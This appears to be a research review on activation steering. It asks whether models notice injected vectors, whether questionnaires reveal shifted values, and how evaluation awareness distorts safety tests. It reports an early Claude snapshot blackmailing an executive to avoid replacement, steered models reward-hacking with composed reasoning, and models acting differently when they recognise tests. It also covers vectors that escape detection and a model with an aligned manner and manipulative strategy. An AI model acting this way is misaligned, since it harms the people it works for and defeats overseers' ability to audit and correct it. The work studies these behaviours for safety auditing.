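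No trained model raised a false alarm in the main test, which included 125 runs without a vector. With so few runs, the true rate could still be around 2%. In a separate test of where to add the vector, Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4–6%. The result for Llama 3 8B is also uncertain, because it scored 88% in another of the paper's tests at about the same depth.

Text in the prompt could mislead the detector. Gemma's accuracy fell to 70% when the system prompt set a different topic from the injected concept. This matters for commercial products, where the system prompt usually sets the topic.

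### How strength and direction affect detection

Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe how easy a vector is to detect with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and Σ describes how much activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. The signal is the size of the shift that steering causes, and the noise is the normal variation in the same direction, so a shift is easier to detect in a direction where activations normally vary little.

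Suppose that a model's activations have two numbers per token, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a push is its length divided by the standard deviation in its direction, so a push of length 1 has an SNR of 1/2 = 0.5 along the first and 1/0.5 = 2 along the second. An ideal detector that wrongly flags 1% of unsteered runs will catch 9% of steering vectors with an SNR of 1, 37% with an SNR of 2 and 95% with an SNR of 4. Making a vector four times as strong can therefore raise its chance of detection from 9% to 95%.

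Trained Gemma showed an even sharper threshold. It detected 0% of vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The formula, fitted exactly to the last two figures, would predict about 29% detection at 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The formula explains why there is a threshold but doesn't predict the detection rates accurately.

Direction matters because the formula assumes that the detector knows which vector to look for. If it looks for w instead, the signal is proportional to wᵀΣ⁻¹v, which can be close to zero however detectable v would be to a detector made for it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by building vectors for concepts in other ways and scaling them to the same average length:

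| Method | Cosine with the vector type used in training | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.287 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

They conclude that the models learned to recognise particular directions instead of disturbances in general. This is partly because training taught the models to say "no" when the vector was random. Vectors that avoid detection can still be effective. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a related form of principal component analysis to build a "cat" vector that made Qwen talk about cats unprompted.

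### Detection without resistance

Models trained to notice steering were more easily steered than the originals in a test by Fonseca Rivera and Africa. The test used 150 factual questions and vectors pointing towards a specific wrong answer. All five models gave that wrong answer more often after training, with the smallest increase in Qwen 2.5 7B (from 24.2% to 28.6%) and the largest in Gemma (from 14.1% to 39.6%).

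Part of this increase comes from what the test counts as success. At high strengths, the original models often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the wrong answer. At a strength of 32, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were garbled. The trained models stayed fluent and often gave wrong answers. The original models' lower scores are therefore partly due to garbled text rather than better resistance to steering.

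The safety test doesn't depend on garbled answers in the same way. The researchers sent Qwen 2.5 32B 100 harmful requests while steering it towards compliance:

| Steering strength | Complied, original model | Complied, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Most of the gap was there before any steering, so detection training alone had weakened refusal. But the trained model was also more sensitive to the vector. Its compliance rose by 32 points between no steering and the highest strength, compared with 18 for the original model.

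Training also damaged other abilities, most severely in Gemma and less in the Qwen models. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the weight changes at 70% of their full size raised the scores to 67.0% and 66.5%, but detection fell from 95% to 77%.

One of the two reasons Fonseca Rivera and Africa give for the lack of resistance is that reporting the steering and answering the prompt use different pathways. In Gemma, the disturbances from different concepts gradually turned towards a shared direction that makes the model say it has detected something. Their cosine similarity with this direction rose from about 0.2 where the vector was added to 0.75 in the final layer. This process does not remove the vector's effect on the rest of the answer.

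The second possible explanation is that fine-tuning damages factual recall and refusal. This is plausible because Cao and colleagues found that even training on secure code made a model answer more harmful requests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to fine-tune another copy of the model just as heavily on an unrelated task and steer it the same way.

The experiment also doesn't show that a warning is useless. In the tests as the paper describes them, the model answered without first checking for steering and deciding what to do. A separate program could ask the model to check, then withhold its answer if it reported a steering vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite steering, but they don't know whether a model trained this way would still detect steering at a high rate.

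### Would a model notice a trait vector?

A detector trained on concepts such as "London" might not notice a vector for manipulation. In *Steering Awareness*, Gemma did detect 93% of the vectors for a group of new concepts that included "betrayal", "mercy" and "ego", at a strength of 4. But a vector made by asking a model about betrayal mainly represents a topic, whereas a trait vector represents a way of answering questions on any topic. Berg and Lulla's label and contrast searches found no features in common, which suggests that this distinction matters.

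Persona vectors also come from a different comparison than concept vectors. Every concept vector is computed by subtracting activations for the same 152 everyday words, so the concept vectors may share a component that the detector has learned to recognise. A persona vector is computed by comparing two sets of full answers and may lack that component. Measuring the cosine between the two kinds of vector would be a quick first check, but steering the trained models with both would be a stronger test.

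The closest thing to a direct test is a preliminary experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They made a vector from the difference between Qwen and a copy with emergent misalignment, then asked the original model, using their usual method, whether it had detected an injection. The vector raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 2.0 percentage points, but it raised "yes" answers to ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by 16.6 points. The researchers therefore don't interpret the result as detection.

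One version of the question, which used poetic language to ask whether anything was "echoing", did much better. The probability of "yes" rose by 32.9 points, compared with 0.7 for the control questions. That might be a real signal, but it was the exception among many combinations of wording and background text, so it would need to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that its standard method failed to produce a working "evil" vector, but a vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did bring out the trait. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning. This suggests some resistance to the trait, but a model can refuse to be evil without recognising that anyone has edited its activations.

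### Recovering from steering without training

Models sometimes recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while it explained how to calculate probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

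Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved over its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, because weak vectors left little to correct and strong ones left the model unable to write a better answer.

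The model probably doesn't need to detect the vector to restart its answer. McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of off-topic answers to an unsteered copy, and it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases. The steered model restarted in 2–3% of comparable cases. About 95% of the unsteered copy's attempts to correct itself succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The model can evidently notice the problem from the text alone, and the vector makes it harder to fix.

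The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of the steered model's text after different beginnings. The text scored 8.7 out of 100 with no prepared beginning, 30.4 when the model continued from a clean, on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may help more than ordinary text does, or some process inside the model may partly counteract the vector.

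Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

Berg and Lulla also used Llama 3.3 70B when they steered a model towards Dark Triad traits, but these results don't show that it would recover from that. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features because it is harder to tell when they have pushed an answer off-topic, and they left steering towards harmful content for future work. Body positions are obviously out of place in an explanation of probability, whereas manipulative advice about a colleague can stay on topic throughout, giving the model no comparable reason to stop and start again.

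## Do the model's stated values reveal the shift?

A model's stated values are weak evidence of how it behaves after steering. Stated values are what a model writes when someone asks about them: its answers to questionnaires, the options it says it prefers, and the principles it claims to follow. Asking is an easy way to look for a harmful shift and requires no access to activations. However, researchers have changed how models describe themselves without changing their choices, and have also done the reverse.

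A model's stated values are distinct from the developer's published description of the character it wants the model to have, which might include being honest, helpful and harmless. Steering doesn't alter that document, and a steered model may still recite its contents correctly because it learned them in training. This shows only that the model can reproduce them.

Conduct here means what a model does in a task, such as the advice it gives or whether it cheats. An edit can have four outcomes:

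| | Conduct changes | Conduct stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated values change** | Asking the model gives a useful warning | Asking the model gives a false alarm |
| **Stated values stay the same** | Asking the model misses the shift | The edit has no visible effect |

The label-search features that Berg and Lulla used are an example of the false alarm, at least on their two main scales.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

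In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured its stated preferences and its conduct. They used vectors for 171 emotion concepts, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They stress that these vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who experiences it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across emotions from each emotion's average.

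Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half of that variation. This step reduces the influence of features unrelated to emotion, but the main findings held without it.

To check that the vectors respond to meaning as well as emotional words, the researchers wrote a prompt in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose, from safe to life-threatening. As the dose rose, the activations moved further along the "afraid" vector and less far along the "calm" one.

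### Steering the model's preferences

The preference test used 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

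Sofroniew and colleagues then steered half of the activities, adding a vector only at the tokens that described them. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of winning a comparison is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two scores. If two activities start level and one gains 212 points, the model should prefer it about 77% of the time. If it loses 303 points instead, the figure is about 15%. Across 35 vectors, the steering effect closely followed how well each vector had tracked the model's preferences beforehand, with a correlation of 0.85.

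These changes are substantial, but they don't reverse the model's preferences. Adding 212 points to the fraud's score would raise it to 795, still far below the score for formatting tables. The model also only picked a letter and never carried out the activity.

The result also depends on where the researchers added the vector. They made particular options more or less attractive, which is different from giving the model new values. Adding the same vector at every token would push both options in a similar way, so the model's choice between them might hardly change. An auditor who compares preferences before and after could then miss the edit.

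### Blackmail and cheating

The same kind of steering also changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a blackmail test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

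Steering the snapshot with the "desperate" vector or away from "nervous" increased the blackmail rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Moderate steering with "anger" also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A test that counted only blackmail might therefore score the model steered most strongly with "anger" as an improvement.

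In a second test, the model had to write code under requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task asked for a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model could pass by exploiting a pattern in the test cases, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. The "desperate" vector increased cheating and the "calm" vector reduced it. The paper also reports that emotion vectors affect sycophancy.

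The model's text didn't always show the effects of steering. When Anthropic's researchers steered away from "calm", the model cheated more, and its text included outbursts in capital letters, open deliberation about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no signs of distress. Inspecting the code could still have revealed the cheating.

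This comes close to a change in behavior that doesn't show in what the model says, but emotional tone isn't the same as stated values. A more direct test would be to ask the steered model whether exploiting a flaw in a test is acceptable, then compare its answer with the code it writes.

Anthropic suggests monitoring these vectors during training and deployment as an early warning of misaligned behaviour. It also warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to conceal the underlying representations. A similar problem could arise if a developer trained a model to give reassuring answers about its values, because its questionnaire scores would improve even if its behaviour did not.

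### The gap in ordinary models

Even without steering, a model's description of its personality is a poor guide to its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires about the Big Five traits and self-control. The models also completed tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether they change a moral judgement after a user disagrees.

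Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

Matching people is a demanding standard, however. Agreeable people tend to conform more, but a model could describe its agreeableness accurately without showing the same connection. The prompting experiment in the same study avoids part of this problem by looking at changes within a model. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tested whether the models' answers could be used to identify which ones had received the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the prompt by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy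 left the odds almost unchanged. So the prompt changed the models' self-descriptions far more than their sycophancy, the only behaviour the study measured for agreeableness.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour directly. They used nine evaluations, covering sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking among other things. For sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to estimate those rates. The correlations between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations, were low:

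| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

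A model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge. For harmful behaviours, the models also estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

These results matter for steering because a generic description of AI assistants has no obvious reason to change when one model's behaviour does. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but changed the behaviour, so the model partly described how it used to behave. They didn't test steered models, and their correlations concern which situations bring out a behaviour most, whereas an auditor needs to know whether a model's answers change when the overall rate of the behaviour does.

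Other studies show that the gap depends on the question. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' ratings of preference statements were inconsistently related to their choices in matching scenarios. For several traits, higher ratings generally went with lower behaviour scores. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), detailed questions predicted models' behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict their own, when both tests were in the same session. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and implicit bias. A model that has just described its intentions may act in line with them because the description is still in its context, so an auditor should run the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate sessions.

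### Steering words and conduct separately

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about steering. The researchers steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk-taking, then gave each one two questionnaires and two gambling tasks. In one task, the model is told that a bad card brings a loss and chooses how many cards to turn over. In the other, it chooses how far to inflate a balloon that may burst.

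The researchers built steering vectors from several kinds of material, including instructions for the task, the model's own earlier choices, descriptions of risk-takers and Big Five profiles. They measured each effect as the difference between adding and subtracting the vector, divided by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors. An effect had to lie more than 3.5 of these units from the random vectors' average to count. The median effects were:

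| Source of the vector | Effect on gambling | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The two questionnaire figures for task instructions come from a general personality inventory and a questionnaire about risk. Vectors made from descriptions of people changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed gambling behavior in none. Stronger steering didn't remove this difference. One of the vectors followed the persona-vector method, so the result is especially relevant to trait steering.

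The task instructions seemed to affect both what the model said and what it did, but much of their effect on gambling came from shortcuts, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the shortcut directions from these vectors, only 32% of the effect remained.

The vectors that changed the model's gambling were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its questionnaire answers, so the researchers could combine them. Adding one of each moved both measures towards risk. Reversing one of the two moved the measures in opposite directions in 69–89% of combinations. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious.

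The same may not be true of manipulation or callousness. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other gambling task, so they hardly changed risk-taking in general. The model's unchanged answers to a questionnaire about general attitudes to risk may therefore have been accurate. A vector that made a model callous in many situations might change its self-description more. The researchers also measured the probabilities of answers in laboratory games, not decisions with real consequences.

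Other evidence also suggests that trait vectors can affect questionnaire answers more than ordinary answers. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that steering had little visible effect when models described a difficult decision or replied to an unhappy customer. The paper notes that personality may be hard to see in such answers, or the situation may override the vector. Feng and colleagues' persona vectors did change the traits that judges saw in prose, so the outcome depends on the vector and the test.

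### Answers that change with the setting

The wording around a questionnaire can also change the result. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven unsteered models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on the Dark Triad traits. For each trait, the models chose one of four responses to each of about 1,000 everyday situations, and the score was the share of chosen responses that showed the trait.

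The neutral prompt said that the model's answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Other versions gave the model a reason to look good or bad without telling it how to answer. In one, it was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre. In another, the job was to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees. Two more placed the model in a court assessment, where it could gain by appearing either stable or impaired.

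Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when there was a reason to look good, especially in the job application. Scores mostly rose when there was a reason to look bad, but less consistently. Psychopathy scores often started near zero, so they had little room to fall.

Popa and colleagues then added explicit instructions to look bad. When told to project a ruthless profile for the restructuring job, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. Such an instruction is close to an ordinary persona prompt, but the result shows that the models were able to give darker answers than they gave under the implied incentives. GPT-4.1 gave no valid answer to 37% to 61% of the questions under some of these instructions, particularly in the legal version.

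The study has no independent measure of the models' traits, so it can't show that the neutral answers were sincere, as the word "faking" suggests. A model might treat the job application as a role and answer as the applicant would. Either way, auditors have a problem, because someone running a steered service could add a hidden sentence about a job interview to the system prompt and might get better scores on a values questionnaire without changing the vector.

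### What a clean questionnaire can prove

A clean result makes a harmful shift less likely only if the questionnaire would probably have detected one. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has shifted, and that the questionnaire wrongly flags 5% of unshifted models. If it detects half of all harmful shifts, the probability of a shift after a clean result is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%

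If the questionnaire detects only a tenth of harmful shifts, the probability is 9.5%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing. If it detects 95%, the probability falls to 0.6%. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above measures the detection rate for harmful personality steering. The results on risk-taking suggest that this rate depends heavily on how the vector was made.

A changed result is more useful than an unchanged one. If an auditor asks the same questions in the same setting and the answers shift by more than chance would explain, something in the service has probably changed. The auditor still has to test the model's behavior to find out whether the change is harmful, since only the answers may have changed.

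### An aligned manner and a manipulative strategy

A model might also present itself well while pursuing other goals. To explore this, an independent researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character at work and described the results in a forum post. The researcher first filtered out examples that suggested openly malicious intent. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model in new situations, such as running a gaming guild or sharing out scarce resources, and gave it an average of 54 out of 100 for covert power-seeking and 46 for overt misalignment.

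The researcher concludes that a model can seek power without appearing clearly misaligned. The eight-point gap supports this only modestly, because 46 is not a low score for overt misalignment.

The researcher then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used the difference to steer the original. A steering strength of 1 had little effect, but strengths of 3 and 5 sharply raised power-seeking scores. At 5, some answers began with fairness and public welfare, then turned to controlling the narrative and keeping power. The researcher describes these answers as showing an aligned public figure alongside a manipulative strategist.

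This evidence is suggestive but preliminary. Anyone who read the answers to the end would have seen the manipulative part. The mix of cooperative and manipulative language may also come from the training examples, since a Machiavellian character at work would naturally sound cooperative. At high steering strengths, general disruption of the model could also be the cause, and the researcher acknowledges that the switch in tone might come from how the model selects its words.

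### Honesty steering as an audit aid

Steering might also make a model's statements more informative. The honesty vector that raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score came from 50 scenarios that the model answered under both honest and malicious instructions. The method that worked best on MASK adds the vector only at tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary.

In a forum report, the researchers describe giving the vector to an auditing agent. The agent then found hidden behaviours about twice as often in two groups of AuditBench models. The benchmark's honesty-steering tool had a success rate of only 35–39%, slightly below the rate without steering. The vector came from the original model but also worked on the fine-tuned copies, so an auditor with a trusted earlier version of a model might be able to reuse that version's vector.

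The same method made Llama's general answers much worse. They won only about 9% of comparisons with answers from the unsteered model, where 50% would mean equal quality. This would be a serious problem in a public product, but an auditor may accept it during an investigation. A bigger concern is that honesty steering might make a normal model confess to behaviour it doesn't have. AuditBench can't test this because it includes no normal models.

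More honest answers don't guarantee better conduct either. The researchers also tested a copy of Llama that had developed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice. Honesty steering raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, but it still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time, down from 40.7%.

It is also unclear how much honesty steering would help with a model steered to be callous. The AuditBench models had been trained to hide their behaviour, so an honesty vector could counteract that training. But the low rates at which models report injected vectors suggest that a steered model may describe itself wrongly because it has no usable information about the change, and making it more honest would not supply that information.

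## Do tests show how a shifted model behaves in use?

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is now common in leading models and changes what some of them do. It can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

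To check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, evaluators steer them to suppress that recognition. A model steered towards a harmful trait might still behave well whenever it recognises a test, in which case an auditor would miss the shift.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to read what it writes. Many models reason in text before they answer, and a judge model can look for remarks about being tested, which researchers call verbalised awareness. Researchers can also ask a model whether a given conversation is a test, or train a probe on its activations.

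Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared remarks with probes in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one suggests that the model is talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They took the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt as a direction and scored each new prompt by its projection onto that direction. In every model, the score separated real chat messages from questions in the honesty benchmark MASK, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

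But at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers to MASK prompts contained no sign that the model was aware of a test. The probe also didn't predict which prompts would lead a model to mention one. Its rank correlation with the judge's score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher peak correlation. The lack of a mention is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't detected the test.

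A high probe score is not conclusive either, because benchmark questions have a recognisable format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to sort conversations into tests and real use. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On a dataset where some real requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual chat, the best AUC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. Gemma had been recognising the format, and it classified almost everything in that format as a test.

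Only one of the 15 correlations between the six measures of evaluation awareness was statistically significant, so a figure for evaluation awareness means little without the method used to obtain it.

### How often current models recognise tests

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI published in November 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then examined comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in most test runs, but also in a sizeable share of real sessions. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, some real users get the behaviour that it shows in tests.

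Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which describes the model's activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example from a simulated conversation with a user who had become very dependent on the model. The model handled the conversation well and nobody had mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a scored exercise and a synthetic conversation.

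cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects Anthropic's newer figures. They give the share of audit transcripts in which the readouts connect awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. Plain awareness could be more common, and cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 leaves its prevalence unclear.

| Models | What counts as awareness | Rate |
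|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models, in the test | Reasoning mentions a test | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same models, in real use | Reasoning mentions a test | 4.6–23.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Readouts link awareness to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Six open models, on MASK | Judge finds any sign in the text | 0.2–6.1% |

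The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests and definitions differ. Within Anthropic's series, the figures have risen. Anthropic also reported significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Such increases can have mundane causes. For example, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about tests than Opus 4.6, according to the online digest *Evaluation Awareness*, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

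Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also recognise tests. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Models' awareness of being tested was already affecting safety reports in 2025. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to this awareness, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic then withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage from the model card quoted by Willison, the model had often recognised the scenarios, so Anthropic didn't trust the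 results to represent real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

### Recognition doesn't always improve behaviour

In the OpenAI study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they detect that someone is watching.

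The likely explanation is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attack would be expected to ignore it. The researchers caution that they could match tests and real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

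Anthropic's readouts from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 also show both patterns. In some transcripts, the model apparently took the situation for a test, never mentioned it, and behaved well. In others, it apparently recognised that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. A model might comply because it reasons that nothing in a fake environment can do harm. Monitoring had flagged most of these transcripts, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

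There is also evidence that models can behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that called the environment "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with unintended flaws, so its low rate on obvious traps probably overstates its honesty.

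That result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may have reminded the model to behave as well as telling it about the test. But adding a single sentence made a large difference, which suggests that a result from an older model may not carry over to its successor.

### Steering a model away from test recognition

Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic, but OpenAI says each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even scenarios built from real conversations as tests. Alternatively, evaluators can keep the same test and use steering to subtract a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations. If the model then behaves worse, the original test may have missed some of its bad behavior.

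In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues reported that editing a model's activations can weaken behaviour that depends on recognising a test and make its output more like its output in deployment.

Heidari and colleagues later steered four models along the direction from the 16 pairs. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average score for verbalised awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B and by about 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Pushing towards "deployment" didn't consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that steering can make models talk more about being tested, but gives little evidence about whether it can remove awareness.

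The strongest steering also added very large vectors. At a strength of 1, the added vector was about as long as a typical average activation, and some combinations of layer and strength made Qwen3 32B return empty answers. The researchers measured what the models wrote about tests, but did not measure whether the models behaved better or worse.

In 2025, Anthropic used the method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains that the evaluators steered against some of the features that had become much more prominent during alignment training. The features concerned fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. Anthropic ran the test on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and on longer audit conversations.

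According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model mentioned being tested significantly less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests had influenced some of the model's behaviour, including when the model didn't mention it.

Anthropic repeated this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

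The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 relies on reading activations, not steering them, in its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Reading activations can show that a model probably noticed a test, but not what it would have done if it hadn't. The same gap is cheema's main objection to the card for Mythos 5.2, which gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of the test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

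### Did the test hide the behaviour, or did steering cause it?

If a model behaves worse under steering, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have behaved well before steering because it recognised the test. Or steering may have changed its character or weakened its refusals, as vectors for apparently unrelated traits often do.

The features in the Sonnet 4.5 test make the second explanation hard to dismiss. A feature for fake or suspicious content could respond to a contrived test, but also to a phishing email or a customer with a dubious story. With that feature suppressed, a model might help a fraudster because it no longer detects the fraud. The evaluators also selected features that had grown during alignment training. Some may be part of what the training achieved, so suppressing them could partly undo it and make the model behave more like its predecessors. The finding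 that the model remained at least as aligned as its predecessors fits this explanation, but it also fits the first.

Vectors built from the 16 prompt pairs have a different weakness. The pairs contrast a real user with an AI evaluator, so the vectors may capture how the model treats people and machines in general. Steering towards "real user" could make a model warmer or more careful for reasons unrelated to tests.

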